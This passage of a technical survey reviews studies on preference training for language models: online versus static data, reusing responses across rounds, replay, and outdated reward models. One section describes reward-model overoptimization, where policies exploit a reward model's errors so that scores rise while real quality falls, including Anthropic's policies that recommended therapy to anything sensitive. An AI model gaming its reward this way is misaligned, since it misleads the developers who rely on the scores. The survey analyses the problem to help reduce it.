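Switching sources can also make results much worse. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiments on Llama-3, Zephyr and Phi-2 with SLiC-HF, an older loss with a fixed target margin between the two responses. Most results followed the same pattern, but Llama-3 fell from 28.9% after a static round to 12.7% after a second round on its own responses, whereas DPO had gained almost 13 points from the same switch. Sun and colleagues suspect that the difference in the loss is responsible, but they ran no experiment to confirm it.

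### Ten thousand fresh pairs against a hundred thousand static ones

LIONs directly compares quantities of data. Yu and colleagues first trained Gemma-2B to follow instructions, then ran offline DPO on random samples from 264,000 public comparisons. In a final stage, the model generated five responses to each prompt, PairRM selected the best and the worst, and DPO trained the model on those pairs. The paper calls this stage online, although all the responses came from the checkpoint at the start of the stage.

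Arena-Hard measures chat ability on 500 difficult prompts. For these tests, Yu and colleagues used a modified version, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenLLM is an average score across tests of knowledge, math and reasoning.

| Training after instruction tuning | OpenLLM | Modified Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.67 | 8.8 |
| 10,000 static pairs | 55.31 | 12.7 |
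| 100,000 static pairs | 55.96 | 14.9 |
| 10,000 static, then 1,000 own | 55.32 | 12.7 |
| 10,000 static, then 5,000 own | 55.31 | 13.4 |
| 10,000 static, then 10,000 own | 55.32 | 14.6 |

After the same first 10,000 static pairs, training on 10,000 pairs of the model's own responses improved chat performance almost as much as training on another 90,000 static pairs. It did not improve OpenLLM scores, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the source of the pairs, since a model is unlikely to learn new facts or skills from its own responses.

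The nine-to-one ratio probably overstates how much more useful the model's own pairs are. The 10,000 pairs required 50,000 generated responses. Their prompts came from UltraFeedback, which makes up only 23% of the static mixture, while summaries make up 28%, so some of the gain on a chat benchmark may come from using prompts that are more like chat. With 500 prompts, each Arena-Hard score also has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, nearly as large as the entire gain from the last stage.

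The results of the final recipe on Llama-3-8B, which used a larger static set and 60,000 pairs of the model's own responses, support the same division. The static stage raised the OpenLLM score by 2.6 points and the last stage by only 0.1. On AlpacaEval, the static stage added 3.9 points and the last stage 5.0, for a final score of 26.8%, compared with 22.9% for Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the model. The division is less clear for Gemma-2B, where the static stage raised OpenLLM by 0.57 points and the last stage by 0.63.

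### How many fresh labels static data can save

Theory offers a more general way to count what a static dataset is worth. In *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025), which concerns reinforcement learning in general, a learner starts with $N_0$ stored examples and collects $N_1$ new ones. Its shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_0/C + N_1}},$$

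where $C$ is larger when the stored data covers good behavior poorly. Each stored example counts as $1/C$ of a new one. If $C = 20$, then 60,000 static examples are worth 3,000 fresh ones, and a developer who would have needed 10,000 fresh examples needs only 7,000. The saving stays at 3,000 however many fresh examples the target requires, so static data matters most when the budget for new labels is small.

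In preference training, the learner sees only which of two responses was preferred. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* analyzes this case under the Bradley-Terry model and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of a response. A comparison gives information only about features in which the two responses differ. If all the pairs in the fixed dataset differ in politeness but not in accuracy, the learner can estimate how much people value politeness but not how much they value accuracy.

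The paper's method keeps the static data throughout and adds a batch of fresh comparisons in each round. The current best policy writes one response to each prompt, and there are two options for the other:

- The reference model writes it. This is simple, but the guarantee assumes that the static pairs already cover the ways in which the best policy differs from the reference model. It also assumes a static dataset of about the same size as the fresh data. Llama 2 came close to this balance, with 1.5 million static comparisons and 1.4 million new ones.
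- A second policy writes it, chosen to produce the response whose reward is most uncertain relative to the first one. This works without any static coverage and takes a number of fresh labels roughly proportional to $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ for a shortfall of $\varepsilon$. But nobody can calculate this uncertainty exactly for a neural network, so in practice developers use substitutes such as the disagreement among several reward models.

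Good static data therefore makes deliberate exploration unnecessary, but these theorems don't show how many labels that data saves. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) try to work out that number in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*. Their algorithm, HPO (unrelated to HyPO), collects one new comparison per round, then trains with DPO on all the fresh comparisons so far and $\gamma$ pairs drawn at random from the static dataset. With $\gamma = 0$, the method is purely online. An extra term encourages exploration by lowering the probability of responses that the model already tends to write.

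The analysis makes two main assumptions. Some setting of the model's weights must give exactly the best policy, and no policy may change the log-probability of any response by more than $V_{\max}/\beta$ relative to the reference model. For rewards based on $d$ features, Bose and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a purely offline or purely online method has a shortfall of at least the order of $\sqrt{d^2/n}$ after $n$ comparisons. They then state that with $T$ fresh comparisons, HPO's shortfall is at most of the order of

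$$\sqrt{\frac{d \cdot d_{\text{hyb}}}{T}},$$

leaving out logarithms and a factor that grows exponentially with the largest reward. Here $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is the number of independent feature directions that the static pairs cover poorly. With 100 directions, 20 of them poorly covered, HPO would need only a fifth as many fresh labels as the worst case for purely online learning.

Unlike some earlier theory, this result doesn't require the static responses to be good. A comparison between two bad responses can still show how much people value the features that differ between them.

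However, the claimed saving is probably too large. The proof drops the terms for learning about the 80 well-covered directions, although its own formula makes each of them positive. With those terms restored, the bound in this example supports a saving of less than a quarter instead of four fifths for $V_{\max} = 1$ and 10,000 fresh labels, even with the best choice of $\gamma$. The comparison also isn't quite like for like, because the lower bounds concern the hardest possible problems, while the upper bound benefits from a dataset with good coverage.

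A small experiment by Bose and colleagues, which involved no language model, supports the general idea. They simulated prompts with 500 possible responses and a reward based on 100 features, and gave HPO 500 static pairs from the reference policy. Offline methods did poorly on this dataset. After some additional fresh comparisons, HPO had a smaller shortfall than purely online methods with the same total number of comparisons.

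All of this also assumes that the static and fresh labels reflect the same preferences, but public datasets often combine labels from crowdworkers and several AI judges. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) relaxes this assumption by estimating the competence of the raters who labeled the static comparisons and using that estimate when the online phase begins. In similar simulations, this greatly reduced the total reward lost during learning.

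The fixed data can also consist of demonstrations instead of comparisons. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the reward lost during later online preference learning approaches zero as the number of expert demonstrations grows. This fits the usual practice of training a model on written examples before preference training.

### When static data beats the model's own responses

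The studies seem to disagree about which single source is better. The disagreement is clearest in four models because they form two pairs with nearly equal starting scores and were all trained on UltraFeedback prompts. The last three columns are AlpacaEval 2.0 scores.

| Starting model | Judge of the training pairs | Before DPO | Static pairs | Own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | PairRM | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
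| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 |

The starting score doesn't decide the matter, because the models in each pair behaved differently. Static data was 7 points better for Zephyr and slightly worse for Tulu-3. The two Llama models gained about equally from static data, and Song and colleagues' DPO run on Llama-3 ended close to the same level, at 28.4. But one of the two gained 9.4 points from its own responses and the other only 2.9. Sun and colleagues' stages can't explain that difference by themselves. The two studies used different judges, and may also have differed in how many responses the model wrote per prompt and how the researchers tuned the training. Li and Khashabi acknowledge that better settings might have changed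 their comparison.

The quality of the alternative matters too. In *CroCo* (2026), which concerns preference tuning across languages, EuroLLM-9B did better after training on its own responses in 10 of 14 settings. With responses from aya-3B instead and everything else unchanged, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often zero or slightly negative. *CroCo* concludes that the source of the responses matters here and their quality doesn't. But aya-3B has only a third as many parameters as EuroLLM-9B, so weaker responses could also explain the result. UltraFeedback is a stronger alternative, since its responses come from many models, including GPT-4.

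The case for starting with static data is therefore strongest for a developer with a weak starting model and a varied set of good responses. It is weaker when the model already beats most of the stored responses, especially on math or code, where correcting the model's own mistakes is most useful. None of the models in these comparisons has more than 9 billion parameters, and today's best models would easily beat most of UltraFeedback's responses. The dataset's prompts stay useful longer than its responses, and SIMPLEMIX, HyPO and LIONs all reuse them to generate new responses.

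## Reusing responses across training rounds

Preference training often runs in rounds, which makes it semi-online training with a very long refresh interval. At the start of each round, the current model writes responses to a large set of prompts, and a reward model or a group of labelers picks the better ones. The model then trains on the whole set before writing new responses. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a common version, in which developers also replace the reference model each round and usually stop before ten rounds.

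Shorter rounds seem to work better. *AIPO* (2024) kept the total number of pairs fixed and found that more rounds with fewer pairs each made training more stable and raised the best result. It settled on 20,000 pairs per round. At its batch size of 256, one pass over the pairs takes about 78 updates, so the average lag is about 39 updates. Training in rounds also made the model more prone to winning comparisons by writing longer responses.

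After each round, developers can discard the older responses, keep them all or renew some of them. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) discards them, but suggests reusing them might improve results. The method in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* keeps them and adds new pairs each round. *SIRI* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, describes this as a way to widen the dataset's coverage.

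The choice has a large effect on the age of the data. If every round adds the same number of pairs and developers keep them all, only a sixth of the data is new in the sixth round, and the average pair is 2.5 rounds old. Suppose they instead keep one pair per prompt and renew a random share $\rho$ of the pairs each round. After many rounds, a share $\rho(1-\rho)^j$ of the pairs is $j$ rounds old, so the average age is

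$$\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} j\,\rho(1-\rho)^j = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

Renewing half of the pairs gives an average age of one round, and renewing 30% gives 2.3 rounds.

### Renewing the lowest-scoring responses

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *OPTune*, looked for a way to renew only some responses without losing the benefit of online training. When they timed online DPO with responses of up to 512 tokens, generation took 71.8% of the time, scoring 0.1% and training 28.1%. Their method works as follows:

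1. In an initial round, the policy writes two responses to every prompt, the reward model picks the better one, and the policy trains on all the pairs.
2. The system ranks the prompts by the reward of their stored responses.
3. The current policy writes two new responses to each of the lowest-ranked prompts, which make up a share $\rho$ of the total.
4. All other prompts keep their existing pairs.
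5. The policy trains on the new and old pairs together, and the next round starts again at step 2.

Low-scoring prompts were chosen because they seemed to have the most room for improvement. When Chen and colleagues compared two successive rounds of full online training, 68.6% of the gain in reward came from prompts whose preferred responses had scored in the lower half in the earlier round.

Part of that figure is probably regression to the mean. Some prompts score low only because the policy happened to write two poor responses, and a second attempt would usually score higher even if the policy hadn't changed. Suppose training improves the expected score by 1 point on every prompt, while luck adds 0.37 points in the lower half and subtracts 0.37 in the upper half. The lower half then accounts for 1.37/2, or 68.5%, of the gain, although the policy improved equally on both halves. Renewing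 unlucky pairs can still help, because it gives the policy better preferred responses to learn from.

A low score can also reflect the prompt instead of the response. The Bradley-Terry loss only compares responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't put the scores for different prompts on a common scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's social chat models, found selection by lowest average score unreliable for this reason. The scores often reflected features such as the conversation's length rather than its difficulty.

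OPTune also changes the loss. Ordinary DPO uses the reward model's scores only to decide which response is better. The weighted version, wDPO, also uses the size of the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{wDPO}} = -\,\sigma\big(\beta_2\,[r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)]\big)\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_w) - \beta\, g(y_l)\big).$$

Here $g$ is the log-probability gained since the start of the round, because the previous round's policy is the reference model. The weight is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as the difference grows, so a clear comparison counts at most twice as much as a tie.

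Because each round starts with a new reference model, a reused pair that the policy has already learned affects training again at half strength. A pair kept for three rounds therefore pushes the two responses' probabilities apart three times.

### How much time this saves

If a full round takes 100 units of time, renewing half of the prompts reduces generation from 71.8 to 35.9 units. The round then takes 35.9 + 0.1 + 28.1 = 64.1 units, which saves 35.9% of the time and makes training 1.56 times as fast. For any share $\rho$, ignoring the tiny cost of scoring, the gain in speed is

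$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.718\,(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.7$, the speedup is 1.27. These two values are the ends of the range that Chen and colleagues report, and they apply only to rounds with partial renewal. If three such rounds at $\rho = 0.5$ follow a round with full renewal, the whole run is 1.37 times as fast.

The saving also depends on how slow generation is. With the 12-fold speedup that Noukhovitch and colleagues got from specialized software, generation would take 6 units against 28 for training, and generating new responses for only half of the prompts would save about 9% of the total time.

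Partial renewal saves a larger share of the time when generation and training overlap. If generation still took 71.8 units and training 28.1, but they ran at the same time on separate GPUs, a full round would take 71.8 units, and renewing half of the prompts would cut that to 35.9. Once the renewed share fell below about 39%, training would take longer than generation, and further reuse would save no more time. *ReFlow* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning, also warns that reusing responses reduces the amount of generation but doesn't by itself guarantee better training overall.

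### Whether the choice of prompts matters

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on 48,000 prompts. GPT-4 compared its responses to 300 test prompts with those of Zephyr-7B-beta, a version trained with offline DPO. Reusing a random half of the responses clearly lowered the result. With wDPO, renewing only the lowest-scoring half did about as well as renewing everything. With ordinary DPO, their method matched or beat full renewal in the first and third rounds and fell slightly behind in the second. They report the same range of speedups.

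The other tests show much less difference between the two ways of choosing prompts. The table gives results after the last round with wDPO. The benchmark column averages scores on tests of common sense, knowledge, truthfulness and math.

| Prompts renewed each round | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Benchmark average | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15.43 | 56.82 | 100% |
| Lowest-scoring 70% | 16.45 | 57.65 | 78% |
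| Random 70% | 15.39 | 57.27 | 78% |
| Lowest-scoring 50% | 15.63 | 56.91 | 64% |
| Random 50% | 15.28 | 57.31 | 64% |

AlpacaEval scores in this range have a sampling error of about 1.3 points, so none of these differences is clear. Reusing a random half of the responses gave a score only 0.15 points lower than regenerating all of them, and it gave better benchmark results than OPTune's selection.

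In a small human study at $\rho = 0.7$, eight students preferred OPTune's responses 24% of the time, preferred those from random selection 15% of the time and otherwise called a tie. OPTune and full renewal performed almost equally well. The results suggest that developers can reuse many responses without much harm, but the evidence that they should renew the lowest-scoring ones is weaker.

### What Llama 2 and Llama 3 kept

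Meta's reports on two older model families describe opposite choices about reusing responses. For *Llama 2*, Meta trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to V5. Up to V4, it used rejection sampling. It generated several responses to each prompt with the most recent model, selected the one a reward model scored highest, and trained the next version to imitate it.

Up to V3, Meta used only the responses from the round before. The models improved overall, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines in poems. The developers noticed the loss of rhyming by reading responses rather than through a benchmark. For later versions, Meta added the best responses from all earlier rounds. The report says this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but it gives no figures.

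Llama 2's reused responses were single good examples for the model to imitate, with no rejected counterparts, so they differ from the old preference pairs that the repair is sometimes used to justify keeping. Each new version also started from the base model, according to the report. If that applies to the whole of fine-tuning, V3 didn't inherit V2's weights, so it could lose an ability because the new data had too few examples of it.

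*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new human judgments and new responses from the latest models. Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO, which came from the best models of the previous rounds. Meta explains that these responses are closer to the policy's own output. It also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and gave better results, especially on following instructions.

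Recent batches still contained some variety because labelers compared responses from two different models for each prompt. The models could differ in their training data and strengths, such as coding. DPO then used only pairs in which the labeler rated one response "better" or "significantly better" than the other.

Llama 3 had another way to preserve older abilities. Before DPO, each round trained the model on example responses. The latest or best available model generated these from prompts used in the human annotation work, typically producing 10 to 30 responses per prompt, and the reward model selected the best. Meta could therefore keep a prompt while replacing its response. This may be why dropping older pairs from DPO was acceptable, though the report includes no separate test of this.

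### What newer models keep

Recent reports also describe reusing prompts while replacing the responses. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of open models, took its prompts from an existing preference dataset and discarded that dataset's responses and labels. During online DPO, the current policy writes new responses to each batch of prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form a pair. Online DPO alone was enough for the 8-billion-parameter model. With the same approach, the 70-billion-parameter model began to write short, brittle responses, so offline DPO on a fixed set of pairs made from the same prompts was added before the online stage.

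Meta's social chat models went through 15 versions, with conversations from Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger as a source of training data. Nie and colleagues describe three different policies for old data:

- They rebuild the set of best responses for every new version, using the most recent conversations.
- They train the reward model on every batch of judgments collected so far.
- They keep Llama 3.1's original training examples and preference data in the mix to protect general abilities.

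Keeping the original data didn't fully protect those abilities. The seventh version scored 50.5% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it started from. On MBPP, a test of simple programming, it scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0%. Other abilities changed less, with the grade-school math score falling from 95.1% to 92.3%. These scores don't show how much worse the losses would have been without the original data.

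Prompts can also become outdated. Nie and colleagues trained the same checkpoint on conversations with either the latest model or earlier versions, then tested the results with real users. The newer conversations led to 10.6% more engagement among users who chatted at all, and 1.6% more on a measure of how regularly people used the product. The policy wrote new final responses in both cases, so old final responses don't explain the difference. But the prompts were unfinished conversations that included earlier replies from whichever model the user had been talking to. Users' topics may also have changed over time, which would favor recent conversations for reasons unrelated to the policy.

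### Forgetting and slower learning

Dropping old data can make a model forget, as the V3 example suggests. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) measured this by training a model with DPO on harmlessness data and then on helpfulness data. The average margin by which the model favored the harmless response in a pair fell 24%, from 0.925 after the first stage to 0.707 after the second.

The forgetting was partial. After training on both datasets, the model still ranked more than half of the first dataset's pairs correctly, whichever dataset came first (61.4% in one order and 55.4% in the other). In some other settings, later training left the earlier preferences unchanged or even strengthened them. However, harmlessness and helpfulness often conflict. After training on harmlessness alone, the model ranked only 38.1% of the helpfulness pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. Rounds that all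 cover the same mix of goals should cause less forgetting than a complete switch from one goal to another.

Similar trade-offs appear in other kinds of training. *ABot-ER* (2026) describes six rounds of training for a model that reasons about physical tasks. The released model scored 0.93 points higher than the sixth round's model at locating objects and places to act on, but 3.96 points lower at organizing long sequences of actions.

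Keeping old data has the opposite drawback, since the learner trains on responses that no longer reflect the current policy. The clearest evidence comes from reinforcement learning on math, where reusing old responses is called experience replay. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* finds that replay can greatly reduce generation without lowering final performance. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a well-chosen store of responses reached the same accuracy with up to 40% less computing. Each update taught the model slightly less but took less computing, because fewer new responses were generated. A larger store slowed learning further but made it more stable. Replay also helped preserve the variety of the model's responses.

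Whether replay is worthwhile thus depends on how expensive new responses are to generate and label. When generation takes most of the compute, replay can make training progress faster per GPU hour, even if progress per update is somewhat slower. The case for reuse should be even stronger when human labels are the main expense, because each new pair needs a new judgment.

### Limiting the age of reused responses

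Stored responses can harm training if the system keeps them too long. In GRPO, a response that scores 3 in a group averaging 1 has an advantage of 2. Once the policy's average has risen to 3, that response is only typical, but a system that reuses the stored advantage would still push the policy toward it. DPO pairs are less prone to this problem because the preferred response remains better than the rejected one however much the policy improves.

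In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) store responses for reuse and delete any older than a fixed number of training steps. Each batch keeps all its fresh responses and adds some stored ones, with a preference for those with large positive or negative advantages. This method did better than ordinary GRPO and simpler forms of replay on five math benchmarks with three model sizes.

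The limit can also be gradual. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lowers a response's priority as it ages and deletes the lowest-priority responses when the store is full. Recalculating the priorities of 100,000 stored responses takes at most a tenth of a second and can run while the GPUs are training. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains driving models in rounds. Each new round includes a limited sample from earlier rounds and a fixed share of real driving data.

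OPTune has no such limit. A pair can remain in the set for the whole run as long as its score stays high enough, even if the reward model has overrated it. Chen and colleagues ran too few rounds to test whether this becomes a problem. A maximum age would be simple to add, but these methods for math and driving don't establish what it should be for preference pairs.

### Old responses as the rejected half of a pair

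Responses from earlier model versions can be useful because they are worse. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that judge their own responses and train on the resulting pairs with DPO. As such a model improves, its worst responses improve too. Over four rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the quality gap between the preferred and rejected responses shrank to about a ninth of its initial size. Nearly identical responses have nearly identical gradients, which cancel in the DPO update.

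In their remedy, the initial and current models each write seven responses to every prompt. The current model's best response becomes the preferred one, and the lowest-scoring response from either model becomes the rejected one. After four rounds, this raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 19.7% to 29.1%, or from 19.9% to 25.7% with a correction for length.

Some of the gain may come from choosing the worst of 14 responses instead of the worst of seven. The full method also uses a temporary, further-trained model to write better preferred responses. It reached 29.4% in two rounds. Its advantage was much smaller with a 70-billion-parameter model, where the length-corrected score rose from 35.6% to 38.7%.

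## When the feedback itself is out of date

Fresh responses can still receive outdated judgments. In most of the online training described so far, a reward model scores the policy's newest responses, but it was trained on comparisons between older ones. A lag of 0 therefore guarantees only that the responses are new. The judgments behind their scores may be months old, and the labelers may never have seen responses like these. Old responses can also receive newer judgments, as when Li and Khashabi relabeled UltraFeedback with a reward model.

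### How the score can rise while quality falls

Suppose that a summary with $d$ details has a true quality of $6d - d^2$, so that three details are ideal and more make it cluttered. The starting model writes summaries with zero, one or two details, and people judge those. A very simple reward model that can only represent a straight line then learns that each detail adds 4 points:

| Details | True quality | Reward model's score |
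|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 9 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 16.3 |
| 6 | 0 | 24.3 |

The scores are roughly right for the summaries that people judged. Training against these scores teaches the policy to add details, which improves the summaries up to the third detail. After that, the score keeps rising while quality falls, which is called overoptimization. The KL penalty limits overoptimization, but also limits how much the policy can improve.

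In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic measured the problem by splitting their comparisons into two halves and training a separate reward model on each. They used one to train the policy and the other only to score the results. The two sets of scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, so part of the apparent improvement came from exploiting the first model's errors.

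This test probably understates the problem. Both reward models were trained on the same kind of older responses, so they may make the same mistakes, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Crowdworkers' ratings of the policy during training are more direct evidence, and they didn't match the reward models' predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the change in the policy's responses.

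Overoptimization appeared at an earlier stage of the project, when many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. These policies had harmlessness scores near the top of the range that the comparisons covered, where the data provided little guidance. Crowdworkers had tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful of two responses each time, so the reward model learned what to avoid but had few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests.

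### Renewing the judgments every week

The remedy that Bai and colleagues tried was to collect new judgments of the policy's latest responses. Each iteration of their roughly weekly cycle had three steps:

1. Crowdworkers chatted with the best policies so far and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn.
2. The researchers added these comparisons to all the earlier ones and trained new reward models.
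3. They trained new policies against the new reward models, instead of continuing to train the old policies.

Over about five weeks, crowdworkers added 22,000 comparisons to the existing 96,000 on helpfulness. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so the crowdworkers talked to several versions of the policy at once.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models. To check that the gain didn't just come from having more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings and the same number of comparisons. One set had 44,000 comparisons of the first model's responses. The other had about 15,000 of those, 15,000 from the weekly cycle, and 15,000 in which an early reward model picked the best of several candidate responses, usually 16. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixed set. The test shows that newer comparisons helped more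 than additional old ones, but it can't separate the effect of the weekly cycle from that of the comparisons that used the reward model's picks.

Newer comparisons are also harder to learn from. The final reward model, which had trained on all three kinds of data, predicted the crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for the first model's responses, 70% for the best-of-several responses and 67% for those from the weekly cycle. Two good responses are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. Outdated training data can't explain the decline, because the reward model had also trained on recent comparisons.

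The main drawback of repeated labeling is cost. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes it as effective but expensive and slow. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports two rounds of a similar cycle for agents that follow people's instructions. The first round alone involved collecting 55,000 episodes of a single task, building a tower. Fewer rounds may be enough, since in BPO one extra labeling phase brought much of the benefit.

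### Reweighting old comparisons

To avoid paying for new labels, developers can keep the old comparisons and give more weight to those that resemble what the policy writes now. OCRM, introduced in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), does this by applying importance weights during reward model training.

The probability that a labeled pair appears in the data is the probability of the prompt, times the probability of each response, times the probability that the labeler prefers the first. Only the response probabilities depend on the policy, so the other factors cancel in the weight. If $\pi_1$ wrote the responses and $\pi_i$ is the policy now, the weight is

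$$w(y_w, y_l) = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}.$$

This weight multiplies the reward model's loss on each pair. In the summary example, suppose the policy now always includes one or two details. Summaries without details then get a weight of 0, and the best straight line through the rest adds 3 points per detail instead of 4. This is closer to the truth, since a third detail really adds 1 point. But the new line still adds points for a fourth and fifth detail, because the data contains no summaries with that many details.

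Weights help only because the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly. If it could learn the true curve from the first three summaries, it wouldn't need the weights.

In theory, the reward model needs retraining after every update to the policy. Ackermann and colleagues instead work in stages, each time training a reward model with the current weights and then running PPO on 100,000 responses. They also replace the reference model with the latest policy at the start of each stage, since the new reward model should be most accurate there. Shorter stages worked worse, possibly because PPO's value model starts over in each stage and needs time to become accurate.

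A reward model with 8 billion parameters, used in place of people, labeled about 278,000 response pairs from the starting model and judged the final policies against reference responses. The table shows win rates in percent.

| Policy and task | Standard training | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
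| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The largest model was trained with GRPO and the others with PPO. The gains are large on summaries and modest on chat. Only the first row is an average of several runs. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the large reward model as labeler and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with three stages. In a timed comparison, OCRM took 653 minutes and standard PPO took 549.

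However, the weights probably contribute little to these gains. Exact weights for whole responses would be far too uneven to use, so Ackermann and colleagues limit the ratio to at most 10 and then raise it to the power of 0.001. The largest possible weight is therefore $10^{0.001} \approx 1.002$, and a pair that has become $e^{50}$ times less likely still gets a weight of about 0.95. As a result, the reward model trains on nearly the same data as it would without weights. Removing the limit and increasing the exponent to 0.01 left the win rate almost unchanged, at 74.3% compared with 74.4%.

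In another of their tests, most of the gain came instead from replacing the reference model. In a single run on summaries, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Replacing the reference model while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full two-stage method reached 68.6%. They report no run that retrains the reward model without weights, so the last 1.1 points may not come from the weighting either. A new reference model also mattered more than fresh data for summaries in BPO.

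Like other importance weights, those in OCRM require the probability of each response under the model that wrote it. Developers usually don't have these probabilities for public datasets.

### Feedback from people who use the model

People who use a released model constantly judge its responses by rating them, rephrasing a request or leaving. This feedback is plentiful and requires no labeling fees, but users can only react to versions that the developers have released. If training continues between releases, the learner moves further ahead of the version that users are judging. Training stays on-policy only if each new version reaches users before the next update.

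The work on Meta's social chat models by Nie and colleagues shows what happens between one release and the next:

1. Users talk to the released model, and the system logs their conversations.
2. Filters remove private and unsafe content. The system then drops near-duplicates and balances the rest, so that, for example, no AI character accounts for more than 3% of conversations.
3. Annotators compare alternative responses to these conversations. The developers discard pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to favor such surface features.
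4. New reward models learn from the comparisons, and the developers train the next chat model.
5. In a seven-day test, typically about 10% of users get the new model and another 10% the current one.

Meta released eight versions this way in about nine months, and seven of them increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the product and 19.4% in how much users engaged with it. These numbers measure use, not whether users benefited.

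Although the conversations came from users, the main reward came from annotators. Nie and colleagues found user reactions too noisy even after extensive filtering. They tried to predict five kinds of reaction, including hearts, thumbs-down ratings and written feedback. They used only two predictions, whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up. They used these only to help select example responses for the model to imitate.

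### A search system retrained every week

*CoRe* describes a faster cycle, in which newly written text is scored using clicks from the previous week. The system is part of the search engine of a short-video platform, where people often search right after watching a video. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrites their query using that video as context. Someone who searches for "starter" after a clip about baking might be looking for a sourdough starter. The search engine uses both the rewrite and the original query.

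Nobody rates the rewrites. The reward instead comes from the relevance model that the search engine already uses to score how well a video fits a query. From the logs, the system collects videos that users often clicked and videos that they usually ignored, and it adds five random ones. If $S_{\text{pos}}$, $S_{\text{neg}}$ and $S_{\text{rand}}$ are the average relevance scores of these three groups for a given rewrite, the basic reward is

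$$r = \frac{S_{\text{pos}}^{1.1}}{S_{\text{neg}}}\left(\frac{S_{\text{pos}}}{S_{\text{rand}}}\right)^{0.05}.$$

A rewrite with averages of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.05 earns a reward of about 1.35. A vaguer rewrite might raise the first two averages to 0.5 and 0.45, but it would earn only 1.16 because it fits the ignored videos almost as well as the clicked ones.

Training runs in phases. At the start of each phase, the system builds preference pairs:

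1. The current model writes 30 rewrites of each query.
2. The system scores all of them and pairs each of the two best with each of the two worst, which gives four pairs.
3. It drops pairs in which the rewards are too close.
4. If the original query beats every rewrite by a set margin, the system makes the original the preferred text in all four pairs, with random rewrites as the rejected ones.

The model then makes one pass over the pairs before the next phase. The loss is DPO with two small added terms that keep the preferred rewrites probable. With DPO alone, the average log-probability of a preferred rewrite fell from −20 to −100 in 10,000 updates, whereas with the added terms it rose to −10.

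The developers give three reasons why a fully on-policy method such as GRPO didn't fit. The most important is that it would need more gradient computation. Rewrites have at most 30 tokens, so generating them is quick and training takes most of the time. GRPO trains on all 30 rewrites of a query, whereas the pairs involve only four or five different texts. The second reason is the time needed to copy weights to the generator. If a copy took two seconds, copying after each of 30,000 updates would take almost 17 hours, while training in phases needs only one copy per phase. The third is the load on the relevance model, which also has to serve live searches. With phases, the system can score rewrites in bulk at quiet times. These arguments are plausible, but the paper includes no test against GRPO.

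The first four phases used about 2.4 million searches from four weeks of logs, and each phase improved the rewrites:

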